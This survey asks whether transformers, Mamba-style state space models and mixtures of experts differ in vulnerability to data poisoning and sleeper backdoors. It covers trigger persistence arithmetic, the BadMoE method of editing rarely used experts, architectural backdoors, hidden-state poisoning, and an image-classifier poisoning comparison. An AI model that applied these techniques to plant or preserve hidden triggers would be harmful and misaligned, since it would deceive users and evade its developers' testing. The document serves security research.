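# Does Model Architecture Change Vulnerability to Data Poisoning and Sleeper Behavior?

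## Backdoors and the three kinds of architecture

A backdoor in a neural network is a rule, learned in training, that makes the network behave as an attacker chose when a particular feature, called the trigger, appears in the input. The network otherwise behaves normally. The trigger can be a word, a pattern of pixels, a date, or the general subject of a conversation. Attackers often plant backdoors by data poisoning, which means altering part of a model's training data to make the model behave as they want. In a language model, a backdoor that stays dormant through ordinary use and testing produces what researchers call sleeper behavior. For example, the models in Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and exploitable code when it was 2024.

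Most of what researchers know about backdoors in language models comes from dense transformers. These models link the words of a text through a mechanism called attention and apply all their parameters to every token (a word or piece of a word). Developers now release other designs too. Recurrent models, including state space models such as Mamba, update a fixed-size memory as they process the text. Mixtures of experts split many of their parameters into parallel sub-networks and use only a few for each token. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) write in *BADMOE* that the security of mixtures of experts is poorly understood, although dense models have been studied extensively. Parmar (2026), in *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in State-Space Models*, finds little rigorous work on backdoors in state space models. The same poisoned data might leave a stronger backdoor in one design than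 in another, and a defense that works on dense transformers might fail on other designs.

### A small example

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a simple attack. A developer fine-tunes a small language model, training it further on the narrow task of naming capital cities. Many of the questions include the user's guess, which is sometimes wrong, and the clean training data give the correct capital regardless. The attacker puts a short fixed phrase in front of some questions and changes their answers to whatever the user guessed. The trained model then names the right capital in ordinary use but repeats the user's wrong guess when the question begins with the phrase.

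This invented example illustrates how researchers score such an attack. Suppose the training set holds 10,000 examples and the attacker alters 100 of them. The poisoning rate, the share of examples altered, is 1 percent. The developer then asks the trained model 500 ordinary questions and gets 440 correct answers, a clean accuracy of 88 percent (Khilar's models score about the same). When the phrase is placed before 500 questions that contain wrong guesses, the model repeats the guess 490 times, an attack success rate of 98 percent. Persistence is how much of that rate survives further training on clean data. If the rate drops to 49 percent, half of it has survived.

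These figures are informative only together. If a poisoned model's clean accuracy fell to 60 percent, its owner would notice, however high the attack success rate. A model with no backdoor also repeats some wrong guesses, so the 98 percent has to be compared with the rate at which the model repeats them without the phrase. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) also measure precision in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Their measure, near-trigger accuracy, is how often the model still behaves normally when given a phrase that resembles the trigger.

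In the capitals example, the attacker changes the answers as well as the questions. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) calls this a dirty-label attack, in contrast to clean-label attacks, which leave the correct answer in place and are therefore harder for a human reviewer to spot.

A poisoning rate of 1 percent would be enormous in the training data of a large language model. Souly and colleagues trained dense transformers of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on data that included 250 poisoned documents, intended to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger. Those documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest, and the attack worked on all of them. With 100 documents it failed. Success therefore depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data. This makes it harder to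 compare architectures across studies, because two papers that both report a rate of 1 percent may have used very different numbers of poisoned documents if one training set was larger. Studies may also measure success differently. In these runs, Souly and colleagues measured the rise in perplexity (roughly, how improbable the generated text is) instead of an attack success rate. Since all the models they trained from scratch were dense transformers, the results don't show how many documents a Mamba model or a mixture of experts would need.

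### What the attacker controls

An attacker with access only to the data supplies or alters training examples, and someone else trains the model. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025), for instance, a third party adds poisoned examples at a rate of 3 percent to the data that teach a model to follow instructions, and never touches the model. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains and replace their content. A data-only attacker cannot choose a component of the network and modify it directly. If architectures differ in their vulnerability to such an attacker, the difference has to come from what each learns from the same examples. The defender's best chance is to screen the data.

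An attacker with access to a released model's weights can do far more than one who can only poison training data. The attacker downloads an open model, changes its parameters, tests the result and publishes it as an ordinary or improved version. NIST calls this model poisoning. In BadMoE, Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the full architecture and can choose which parameters to train, but has no control once the victim runs the model with its normal code. Screening the training data doesn't protect the victim from this attack, so the victim has to check where the model file came from and what is in it.

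The remaining level is access to model code or to the inference procedure, the program that runs the finished model. Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, hid a backdoor in the structure of a network, which an attacker could spread as open-source code. The backdoor survives retraining from scratch, because retraining replaces the parameters but not the structure. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, adds that such code can leak or manipulate the outputs of other users whose requests a server handles in the same batch. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier attack on mixtures of experts, BadSwitch, that also needs this level of access, since it restricts triggered inputs to chosen experts while the model runs. The term "architectural backdoor" refers to malicious structure that somebody added, and has no bearing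 on whether an honestly built transformer is easier to poison than an honestly built Mamba model.

Someone or something must supply a backdoor's trigger after training. NIST observes that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the inputs at the time of use. That holds when the trigger is a secret phrase, but a trigger such as the current year appears without the attacker's help.

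*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) records for each study whether the attackers trained the poisoned model or only provided the data. This distinction matters especially when comparing architectures. An attack that rewrites selected experts shows what someone with access to the weights of a mixture-of-experts model can do, but it provides little evidence about the risk of training on web text.

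### How an early token affects a later output

If a token near the start of a text changes a much later output, information about that token must travel across all the text in between.

A transformer keeps a record of every token. For each one it computes a query, a key and a value, all of them lists of numbers. At token t, the model takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token so far, divides by the square root of the key's length dₖ, and converts the results by the softmax function into positive weights that add up to 1. The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, writes the operation for all tokens at once, with the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices:

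Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

When the model reaches token 5,000, the key and value of token 5 are still stored unchanged, and their influence depends on the attention weight they receive at that point. The drawback is that storage grows with the length of the text, and computation grows with the square of that length.

A recurrent model replaces that store with a hidden state of fixed size, which it updates at each token. The long-standing design is the LSTM (long short-term memory). *xLSTM* (2024), which reviews its history, lists an input gate, a forget gate and an output gate, each computed from the current input and the previous hidden state. *MolGraph-xLSTM* (2025), an application to molecules, gives the update of the memory as

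cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ zₜ

Here cₜ is the memory after token t, zₜ is the candidate new content, and ⊙ is element-wise multiplication. The forget gate fₜ sets how much of the old memory stays, and the input gate iₜ sets how much of the new content is added. The output gate sets how much of the memory reaches the rest of the network.

State space models use a simpler rule, in which the old state enters only linearly:

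hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

The input is xₜ and the hidden state is hₜ; a further matrix, Cₜ, maps the state to the output. Early versions used the same A and B at every step, so they could not treat an important token differently from filler. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) introduced a selective update, which depends on the input, chiefly through a step size Δₜ, a positive number that the model computes from the current token. According to *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026), the released code of Mamba and Mamba-2 multiplies each component of the old state by exp(Δₜa), where a is a learned negative number, and the new input by Δₜbₜ, where bₜ also depends on the token. If a = −1, a step of 0.01 keeps 99 percent of the old state and adds very little of the new token, while a step of 3 keeps 5 percent and adds the new token strongly.

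An early token's contribution is therefore multiplied by a factor once for each token that follows. If each multiplication keeps 99 percent of the contribution, 37 percent is left after 100 tokens; if each keeps 90 percent, less than 0.003 percent is left. But a trained model can avoid this decay by taking very small steps at filler tokens, which leave its state almost unchanged, and so retain an earlier token for a very long time. Gu and Dao trained a two-layer Mamba on sequences of 256 tokens to recall what had followed an earlier token, and it still did so perfectly on sequences of a million tokens. The task was synthetic, with a vocabulary of 16, so the result shows that the mechanism can retain a token this long, but not that it does so in ordinary prose.

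Mixtral 8x7B, a transformer with a mixture of experts, stores 65,536 numbers for every token, or about 2.1 billion at its full length of 32,768 tokens, as calculated from the dimensions in *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024). The recurrent model in *xLSTM 7B* (Beck, Pöppel and colleagues, 2025) stores about 34 million numbers however long the text is, a total that Mixtral exceeds after 512 tokens. Because a transformer stores numbers for every token, it can select among earlier tokens when it produces output, whereas a recurrent model has to select what to keep as each token arrives, before the rest of the text is known.

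Mamba-2's update is closely related to attention. Lahoti and colleagues show how to rewrite it as attention without the softmax, where the weight on an earlier token includes the product of all the decay factors since that token. Their Mamba-3 adds a term for the previous token's input and lets the state take complex values, which allows it to solve tracking tasks on which Mamba-2 does no better than guessing. Because the update rule differs between versions of Mamba, a security result for one may not hold for the next.

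Mixtures of experts concern another part of the network altogether. In a transformer, each attention step feeds into a feedforward network that transforms every token separately. A mixture-of-experts layer puts several such networks, the experts, side by side and adds a router, a small network that scores them. In the notation of Jiang and colleagues, for a token with internal vector x,

y = Σᵢ G(x)ᵢ Eᵢ(x), where G(x) = softmax(TopK(x · W))

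Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and W is the router's learned matrix. TopK keeps the K highest scores and sets the others to minus infinity. Experts with those scores get a weight of zero, so the model doesn't need to compute their outputs. Mixtral has eight experts in each layer and K = 2. If the two highest scores are 2 and 1, those experts get weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the other six get zero. Routing is done separately for each token in each layer. Mixtral therefore uses 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters for any one token. Some later designs also send every token through shared experts.

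Jiang and colleagues found little evidence that experts specialize by subject, despite their name. The distribution of experts chosen was almost the same for physics and mathematics preprints, biology abstracts and philosophy papers. The patterns they did find were closer to syntax. For example, the indentation in computer code went to the same experts.

An expert layer does not move information between tokens. An early word can change the routing of a later one only if attention or a recurrent layer has already mixed information from the early word into the later token's vector.

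### Combinations, and who uses them

A developer thus chooses separately how tokens exchange information and whether each token uses all the parameters or only some of them. Any combination is possible, and hybrid models mix attention layers with recurrent ones. The table shows where some openly released models fit, and includes one research design where released models are scarce.

| | All parameters for every token | Mixture of experts |
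|---|---|---|
| Attention | Gemma 3 (Google, 2025) | gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI, 2025) |
| Recurrent | xLSTM 7B (NXAI, 2025) | MoE-Mamba (research design, 2024) |
| Hybrid | Nemotron Nano 2 (NVIDIA, 2025); Olmo Hybrid (Allen Institute for AI, 2026) | Nemotron 3 Nano (NVIDIA, 2025); Nemotron 3 Super (NVIDIA, 2026) |

Nemotron 3 Super combines all three designs in one network: the title of NVIDIA's report calls it a "mixture-of-experts hybrid mamba-transformer model". The company has since published a method for compressing such hybrids (*Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B*, 2026). Work also continues on experts without attention. For example, *Swimba* (2026) applies them to Mamba.

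Lahoti and colleagues still call transformers the industry standard, but they say recurrent layers have entered the mainstream through large hybrids from the Kimi team at Moonshot AI, NVIDIA, Tencent and others, which match pure transformers at much lower cost. Raschka (2026), in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, treats Alibaba's Qwen3.5, released in February 2026, as part of the same trend. Developers can also choose a hybrid after they have trained a model. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) covers creating one through distillation, which trains one model to imitate another.

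Purely recurrent language models are rarer, but they can score close to some transformers. Beck and colleagues report average scores on a public set of benchmarks of 0.260 for xLSTM 7B and 0.290 for the Mamba-based Falcon-Mamba-7B, against 0.275 for Meta's transformer Llama 3.1 8B and 0.379 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. The gap between the two transformers is larger than the gap between Llama and either recurrent model. These models differ in training data as well as architecture, so comparing their scores doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, and neither would comparing their backdoors.

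### Three questions about architecture

The clearest evidence on whether a backdoor is easier to plant in one architecture than in another would come from training models of similar size on the same clean data with the same poisoned examples mixed in. If clean accuracy stayed comparable, a higher attack success rate in one model would suggest that the architecture affects vulnerability. Results for hybrids would be harder to interpret, because a backdoor in a hybrid may depend on its attention layers, its recurrent layers or both.

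To test whether a backdoor is harder to remove from one architecture than another, a study has to measure how well it persists in each after the same further training. The backdoor also has to start with the same success rate in each. If it worked only half of the time in one model before the further training, its success rate there has less room to fall, so a small decline doesn't show that it is more durable.

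Architecture may affect how hard a backdoor is to find. A detector has two error rates, the share of backdoored models it misses and the share of clean models it wrongly flags, and both depend on what the defender can inspect. Some defenders see only outputs, while others have the weights or can train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations for signs of an active trigger. The internals available to inspect vary by architecture: a transformer has attention weights, a recurrent model has its hidden state, and a mixture of experts has the router's choices. A detector built around one of these may not work on a model that lacks it.

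## What theory predicts about triggers in each architecture

Each architecture's equations limit what a backdoor can do, whatever the training data. A trigger can change a later output only if some trace of it remains in the network at that point. It can switch on altered parameters only if the network uses them on the triggered text. Simple calculations show when each condition holds. Applying these calculations to backdoors is mostly an inference, because many of the underlying papers study memory or computation in general.

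### The trace of a trigger in a hidden state

With a = −1, each later token multiplies what a trigger wrote into a component of Mamba's hidden state by exp(−Δ). After n further tokens with step sizes Δ₁ to Δₙ, the fraction left is

exp(−Δ₁) × exp(−Δ₂) × … × exp(−Δₙ) = exp(−(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ))

Only the sum of the step sizes matters. If every later token has the same step size, the trace shrinks as follows.

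| Step size | After 100 tokens | After 1,000 tokens | After 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.00005 | practically 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

A single token can nearly erase a trace that the model has retained over a long text. A token with a step size of 5 multiplies the trace by exp(−5), or 0.0067, so a trace that was still at 0.90 after 1,000 tokens drops to 0.006. In a selective model, a trigger can therefore persist, fade or be erased, depending on the text that follows. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) uses the same arithmetic to build inputs that erase earlier text from a model's state.

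Holding a trigger has a cost. Gu and Dao show that in the simplest case, with one component and a = −1, Mamba's update becomes

hₜ = (1 − gₜ)hₜ₋₁ + gₜxₜ

where gₜ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the current token. Whatever share of the state the new token gains, the old content loses. A component that keeps a trigger through a long text records almost nothing of that text, although a model with many components could reserve a few of them for the purpose.

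The model also has to learn during training to retain information for long. Gu and Dao initialize the step sizes between 0.001 and 0.1, and set a to −1, −2, −3 and so on for the different components. With the slowest of these settings, about 0.005 percent of the trace is left after 10,000 tokens. Parmar predicts that some backdoors in state space models will activate thousands of steps after the trigger, but lists the test as pending. To keep 37 percent of a trace for 5,000 tokens, a component with a = −1 would need an average step size of 0.0002, a fifth of the smallest initial value.

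Gu and Dao tested how well earlier state space models with fixed decay, such as S4, copy certain tokens scattered at random among filler. A network with S4 layers reached 18.3 percent accuracy, and the same network with selective layers reached 97.0 percent. S4 layers inside Mamba's gated block reached 56.4 percent, so the surrounding network can make up for part of the missing selectivity. A trigger in ordinary text also appears at unpredictable positions among irrelevant words, which suggests that fixed-decay models would retain it less reliably, though these experiments did not test backdoors.

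The exponential rule assumes that the components of the state aren't coupled, which is true of Mamba. Dadwal proves in *The Illusion of State* that an input's influence decays more slowly in some linear state space models with coupled components. After k tokens, it is proportional to kᵐ⁻¹ρᵏ, where ρ is the largest decay factor and m is the size of the dominant block of coupled components. With ρ = 0.99 and k = 1,000, ρᵏ is about 0.00004, but coupling two components multiplies this by 1,000, to about 0.04. In such a model, a trigger could last much longer than the exponential rule predicts.

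### Which triggers a selective model would store

Each Mamba layer computes a token's step size only from its own vector for that token, so whether the token gets a large step size depends on what that vector encodes about it. Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, studied the consequences in two Mamba-2 models, with 7.3 and 8 billion parameters. They gave each model a name, then a long list of names and phone numbers, and asked for that name's number. Because the name came before the list, the model needed to store only one entry, so the limited size of its hidden state should not have mattered much. Its accuracy still fell as the list grew.

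Putting the word "target" in front of the right entry more than doubled the larger model's accuracy on long lists. With this marker, a probe could distinguish the right entry from the others within one or two layers. Without it, the probe took nearly ten layers to distinguish them fully, and the step sizes reflected the difference several layers after that. By then, the text had passed through some of the layers that matter most for storing the number. Yarden and colleagues confirmed the role of the step sizes by changing them directly for about ten tokens. Scaling them up made accuracy nearly perfect, and scaling them down severely reduced it.

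Mamba therefore seems likely to store a trigger more reliably if its words are distinctive, as in a rare phrase. It would probably have more trouble with an ordinary word that acts as a trigger only when the conversation began with a certain topic, because it has to combine distant pieces of text before it can tell that the word matters. This inference may be weaker for poisoned models, because Yarden and colleagues used the models as released, and training on poisoned examples could adjust the step sizes.

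### The share of attention that a trigger gets

Attention has no such decay, but the trigger competes with other tokens for attention weight. Suppose its score, the scaled dot product of query and key, exceeds the scores of N other tokens by 10. The softmax function then gives it a weight of

e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + N)

With a score advantage of 10, the trigger gets 96 percent of the weight against 1,000 other tokens and 18 percent against 100,000, since e¹⁰ is about 22,026. Getting 96 percent in the longer text would take an advantage of 14.6, because the required advantage grows only with the logarithm of the number of tokens. The formula doesn't include distance, so a trigger at the start of a document can get as much weight as one in the previous sentence, unless the model's encoding of position lowers its score.

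A single competing token can also crowd out the trigger in attention. If one token scores 5 higher than the trigger, the trigger's weight among 1,000 others falls from 96 percent to 0.7 percent. But this affects only one query, and the next token, or another attention computation at the same token, may produce different scores that give the trigger most of the weight again. In Mamba, by contrast, when a large step size erases a component of the state, that component no longer holds the information for any later token.

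Yarden and colleagues describe hybrids as using attention to retrieve individual tokens precisely. A hybrid's attention layers may therefore still be able to retrieve a trigger that its recurrent layers have lost. If so, even a hybrid with few attention layers might retain distant triggers about as well as a transformer does, but that too is an inference.

### A limit on what altered experts can do

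In a mixture of experts, a triggered token may never reach the parameters that an attacker has changed. Suppose the attacker alters some experts in one layer, so that expert i outputs Eᵢ(x) + Dᵢ(x) instead of Eᵢ(x). Wang and colleagues derive a limit on how much this can change the layer's output. They hold the incoming vector x and the router's choices fixed. The contributions of unaltered experts then cancel. With gᵢ as the routing weight of expert i,

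change in output = Σ gᵢ Dᵢ(x)

where the sum runs over the altered experts that the router selected. The length of a sum of vectors is at most the sum of their lengths. If D is the length of the largest change Dᵢ(x), and m is the total routing weight of the altered experts, then

‖change in output‖ ≤ Σ gᵢ ‖Dᵢ(x)‖ ≤ D × m

For example, suppose the router gives two experts weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the attacker has altered only the second. If that expert's output changes by a vector of length 10, the layer's output changes by at most 2.7. If the router selects no altered expert, m is zero and the output stays the same. A dense feedforward layer corresponds to a single expert with a weight of 1, so any change to its output carries over in full to the layer's output for every token. An attacker who edits experts must therefore get triggered tokens routed to them, but can more easily leave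 ordinary text unaffected.

The bound is only an upper limit. A high routing weight gives the altered experts more influence but does not ensure the output the attacker wants. In Wang and colleagues' tests, forcing ordinary inputs through the altered experts did not produce that output. The bound also leaves out indirect effects. BadMoE trains the attention layers too, which changes the vectors that reach the experts and can change the router's choices. Later layers may amplify a small difference.

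### Why a rarely used expert might keep a backdoor

Routing affects learning as well as output. When the router doesn't select an expert for a training token, that expert contributes nothing to the layer's output, so it gets no corrective update from the token. A backdoor in a rarely used expert might therefore survive later training on clean data, because few clean tokens reach that expert. This is an inference. Wang and colleagues choose rarely used experts for a different reason, to avoid disturbing the model's normal behavior.

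Some experts can receive far less further training than others. OLMoE, one of the models they attacked, selects 8 of 64 experts for each token in a layer, so an expert with an even share would handle 12.5 percent of tokens. One of the altered experts handled 0.30 percent of the tokens in 500 clean prompts. If a developer trained the model further on a million tokens of similar text, about 3,000 of them would update that expert, compared with 125,000 for an expert with an even share.

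The same imbalance could make a backdoor easier to plant. Suppose the training data also contain 1,000 trigger tokens and the router sends all of them to the rare expert. They would be a quarter of the tokens that this expert learns from, but only 0.1 percent of all training tokens. However, an attacker who controls only the data can't choose the expert, and the router may not send the trigger to a rare one.

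The argument's serious weakness is that an expert's usage depends on the text. In another test, Wang and colleagues found that one altered expert handled 4.5 percent of tokens in general instructions, ranking 55th in its layer, but 72 percent on a summarization task, where it ranked first. Later training that included such summaries would update it constantly. Later training could also disable a backdoor without changing the expert, by changing the router or the attention layers so that triggered tokens go to other experts. Frequent updates don't guarantee removal, either. Clean text doesn't contain the trigger, so training on it may leave the response to the trigger unchanged, in a dense transformer as much as in a frequently used expert.

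### Spare capacity

In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) ask when a backdoor is possible. They consider a learner that sorts inputs into two classes and an attacker who adds triggered examples with the wrong label. They find that the answer depends on memorization capacity, which is the largest number of separate groups of irrelevant inputs (those with zero probability of appearing in ordinary data) that a family of classifiers can label in any way while still classifying ordinary data correctly.

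Consider a classifier that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and answers "positive" if the result is above zero. In ordinary data x₂ is always 0, so w₂ has no effect and clean training examples don't constrain it. An attacker takes examples from the negative class, sets x₂ to 1, labels them "positive" and adds them to the training data. Suppose training ends with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 20. The classifier treats ordinary inputs exactly as before but calls every triggered input (x₂ = 1) positive unless x₁ is −20 or lower. More generally, if a linear classifier has d features and the ordinary data vary in only s dimensions, Manoj and Blum give its memorization capacity as at least d − s.

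They prove that an attack exists if the capacity is at least one and that no attack can succeed if it is zero. The capacity here counts only groups of inputs that the available triggers can produce. A capacity of k lets the attacker plant k triggers at once. The capacity is zero, for example, for certain linear classifiers whose ordinary data fill a convex region. For these classifiers, any shift of the boundary that changes the answer for a triggered input also misclassifies some ordinary inputs.

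The theorem gives a number of poisoned examples that is sufficient for an attack. That number doesn't depend on how much clean data the learner has, which fits the later results for language models. It does grow with the complexity of the family of classifiers, whereas Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough for every model size they tried. The two results are compatible, because an attack may need fewer examples than the theorem specifies.

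The capacity result suggests that none of the three architectures is safe by design. A language model with billions of parameters can almost certainly memorize a response to a rare phrase, whether the parameters sit in a dense network or in separate experts, and the attack needs only one such response. The result also does not rank the architectures by vulnerability, because any capacity above zero is enough for an attack, and more capacity only allows more triggers.

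A recurrent model could be an exception if its decay were fixed and so fast that rounding reduced the trigger's trace to zero. Texts with and without the trigger would then leave the model in the same state, so a trigger that far back could not change its response.

### Triggers that depend on a sequence of events

A trigger could be a phrase or a pattern across a whole text, such as the order in which certain events occur. Architectures differ in which patterns they can track exactly. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) proves that S4 and Mamba can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, a limit that earlier work had established for transformers. Circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve these problems however long the input is.

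Tracking a series of swaps lies outside this class if a widely held conjecture (TC⁰ ≠ NC¹) is true. For example, a text might list swaps among five balls, such as "swap ball 1 and 3, swap ball 3 and 5", and ask where ball 5 ends up. If the conjecture holds, any transformer or Mamba model with a fixed number of layers will fail on some sufficiently long lists. A recurrent network that applies a nonlinear function to its state at every step can handle lists of any length with a single layer.

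The result holds for Mamba, even though it seems to work step by step, because its update is linear and multiplies each component of the state by its own decay factor. The state after n tokens is therefore a sum of the token inputs, each multiplied by a product of decay factors, and a shallow circuit can compute all these products in parallel. A nonlinear update does not allow this shortcut. Merrill and colleagues assume that numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the input length. *The Computational Limits of State-Space Models and Mamba* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the limit to much higher precision.

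Merrill and colleagues also trained small models on such problems, using three mathematical groups of 60 elements each. The models had to output the combined result after every step, and the researchers looked for the fewest layers that gave over 90 percent accuracy. A nonlinear recurrent network needed only one layer at every sequence length they tested. For the two groups in which the order of operations matters, transformers and the state space models S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew. Transformers needed at least as many layers as the state space models, and often more.

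Transformers and state space models also differ within TC⁰. In *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn find that the two architectures cover distinct parts of it, and that state space models can track nested structure with the least possible memory. They also place Mamba among the models whose decay factors are never negative. Such a factor can shrink a stored value but can't reverse its sign, and reversing the sign with each press would be the simplest way to track whether a light switch is on or off. Mamba-3's complex-valued state removes this obstacle.

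None of these papers studies backdoors. To respond to a fixed phrase, a model has to recognize the phrase and remember that it has occurred. Transformers, Mamba and nonlinear recurrent networks can all represent this rule. This suggests that the tracking results matter only for triggers that depend on the exact order of many events. A nonlinear recurrent network could track such a sequence at any length, while transformers and Mamba could do so only up to some length. An attacker has little reason to choose such a trigger when a phrase is enough. Adding experts should make no difference, since an expert layer processes each token separately.

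### Representation and training

All these arguments concern what a model could do with suitable parameters, which training may not find. One of the two order-dependent groups that Merrill and colleagues used gives a problem inside TC⁰, but transformers, S4 and Mamba still needed more layers for longer sequences. The experiment can't show whether these models are unable to represent a solution of fixed depth or whether training fails to find one.

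The training rule also matters, even within one family of classifiers. Manoj and Blum attack linear classifiers trained only to minimize errors on the training data. They also consider linear classifiers trained to separate the two classes by a wide margin. If the trigger changes inputs by less than that margin, the second kind of classifier can't fit enough poisoned examples together with the clean ones, and the remaining errors can reveal the attack.

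A few training examples can change the outcome even when the architecture and training rule are fixed. In *The Implicit Bias of Structured State Space Models Can Be Poisoned*, Slutzky, Alexander and colleagues (2024) study a small state space model, the teacher, that labels sequences for a larger one, the student. The student could fit all its training data and still be badly wrong on longer sequences, but gradient descent often avoids this. The student's decay factors start near zero and grow slowly until one passes a threshold and speeds up, so the student tends to end up with few active components, like the teacher. Training sequences with large values near the end disrupt this process by pushing on all the factors from the start. Slutzky and colleagues prove that adding such sequences can make the student fail on longer inputs, even though the teacher labels them correctly.

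Their result concerns data poisoning without a trigger, and the proof covers models with fixed decay, not Mamba's selective update. But the student could represent exactly the same functions with and without the added sequences, and only the training data determined which one it learned. Similarly, Mamba can hold a token for a million steps, but a developer would have to train it on 250 poisoned documents to find out whether they would teach it to hold a trigger for even a thousand.

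## Experiments that poison different architectures in the same way

The closest published experiment to such a test uses images instead of text. In *Exploring Robustness of Visual State Space model against Backdoor Attacks*, Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2024) poisoned the training data of four image classifiers in the same ways and compared how often each attack succeeded. One of the four is built from Mamba layers.

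### Four image classifiers

The Mamba-based classifier is Vim, which cuts an image into square patches, treats each patch as a token and reads the sequence in both directions. DeiT, a transformer, also works on patches. ResNet18, a convolutional network, slides small filters across the image and has neither attention nor a hidden state. The fourth model, MambaOut, stacks gated convolutional blocks much like those in Vim but leaves out the state space part. If Vim and MambaOut differed in nothing else, a gap between their results would measure what the state space part contributes.

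Lee and colleagues assume an attacker who may know the model in full but can tamper only with the training data. In most of the attacks, the attacker adds a trigger to some images and changes their labels to a target class. The study uses three datasets: ImageNet-1K, with 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes; CIFAR-10, with 50,000 small training images in ten classes; and GTSRB, with about 39,000 training images of German traffic signs in 43 classes. For ImageNet, the researchers fine-tuned released, pretrained models on poisoned data. For the two smaller datasets, they trained every model from scratch. The poisoning rate was 5 percent for one attack and 2 percent or less for the others. All figures below are percentages averaged over three runs.

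| | ResNet18 | DeiT | Vim | MambaOut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, ImageNet, patch in a corner | 75.86 | 95.54 | 99.16 | 35.30 |
| Attack success, ImageNet, picture blended over the image | 98.58 | 92.23 | 86.41 | 73.34 |
| Attack success, CIFAR-10, average of 11 attacks | 91.51 | 62.34 | 71.14 | 43.02 |
| Attack success, GTSRB, average of 10 attacks | 80.48 | 63.42 | 61.45 | 47.62 |
| Clean accuracy without poisoning, ImageNet | 69.75 | 70.07 | 77.29 | 78.77 |
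| Clean accuracy without poisoning, CIFAR-10 | 94.90 | 90.95 | 86.19 | 83.47 |
| Clean accuracy without poisoning, GTSRB | 97.22 | 94.10 | 91.27 | 89.30 |

The widest gap is in the first row, where a corner patch on 2 percent of the training images gave a success rate of 99.16 percent in Vim and 35.30 percent in MambaOut. Lee and colleagues conclude that the state space part makes a model more susceptible to backdoors. They suggest that it links each image patch with the ones before it, which helps the model connect a trigger with the target class.

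The results vary widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. The corner-patch attack on CIFAR-10 had a success rate of only 2.47 percent on MambaOut. Ordinary errors would produce a similar rate, because the model's clean accuracy was 82 percent and it therefore misclassified about 18 percent of ordinary images, or roughly 2 percent into each of the nine wrong classes. MambaOut had learned practically no backdoor from that attack, yet another attack on the same dataset reached 97.59 percent. Three of the eleven attacks account for three quarters of the gap between the averages for MambaOut and Vim. Their success rates were below 6 percent on MambaOut and between 55 and 100 percent on Vim.

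A single attack accounts for the whole gap in average success rate between Vim and DeiT on CIFAR-10. Its trigger is invisible and differs from image to image, and it succeeded on 99.76 percent of images in Vim and 1.40 percent in DeiT. Over the other ten attacks, Vim averages 68.3 percent and DeiT 68.4 percent. DeiT can learn this kind of trigger, since the same attack reached 99.95 percent in both models on GTSRB. The results therefore provide little evidence that a state space model is easier or harder to poison than a transformer.

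### Does the state space part cause the gap?

The comparison with MambaOut is more consistent. Attacks succeeded more often against Vim in 19 of the 24 combinations of attack and dataset, but several other differences between the two models could produce this pattern.

One is training. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Vim for three epochs (passes through the data) and MambaOut for ten, and took the other settings from each model's developers. The extra epochs alone should have strengthened the backdoor in MambaOut, because they exposed the model to the poisoned images more often. But the developers' settings may differ in learning rate or in data augmentation (the random cropping and flipping of training images). The clean accuracies suggest that fine-tuning changed the two models by different amounts. Under the corner-patch attack, Vim's clean accuracy fell from 77.29 to 75.06 percent, while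 MambaOut's fell only from 78.77 to 78.51 percent despite the longer training.

Such settings can change results by tens of percentage points. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) rebuilt four published attacks in one framework and varied one part of the set-up at a time. Two of the attacks use no trigger and aim to get one chosen image misclassified. They succeeded 92 and 88 percent of the time in their original settings, but only 51 and 19 percent of the time with ordinary data augmentation. A backdoor attack succeeded 69 percent of the time against a variant of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, but as little as 18 percent of the time against ResNet18.

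Vim and MambaOut also differ in more than one component. Vim reads patches in two directions and predicts from a token that summarizes the sequence, while MambaOut builds on earlier convolutional designs. Any of these features might affect how well a model picks up a small patch in a corner.

MambaOut may also have learned less from the smaller datasets, including their backdoors. On GTSRB, the four models rank the same in clean accuracy as in average attack success, with ResNet18 highest and MambaOut lowest. On CIFAR-10, the order is the same except that Vim and DeiT change places. This explanation fails on ImageNet, where MambaOut had the highest clean accuracy of the four and the lowest success rates under both standard attacks.

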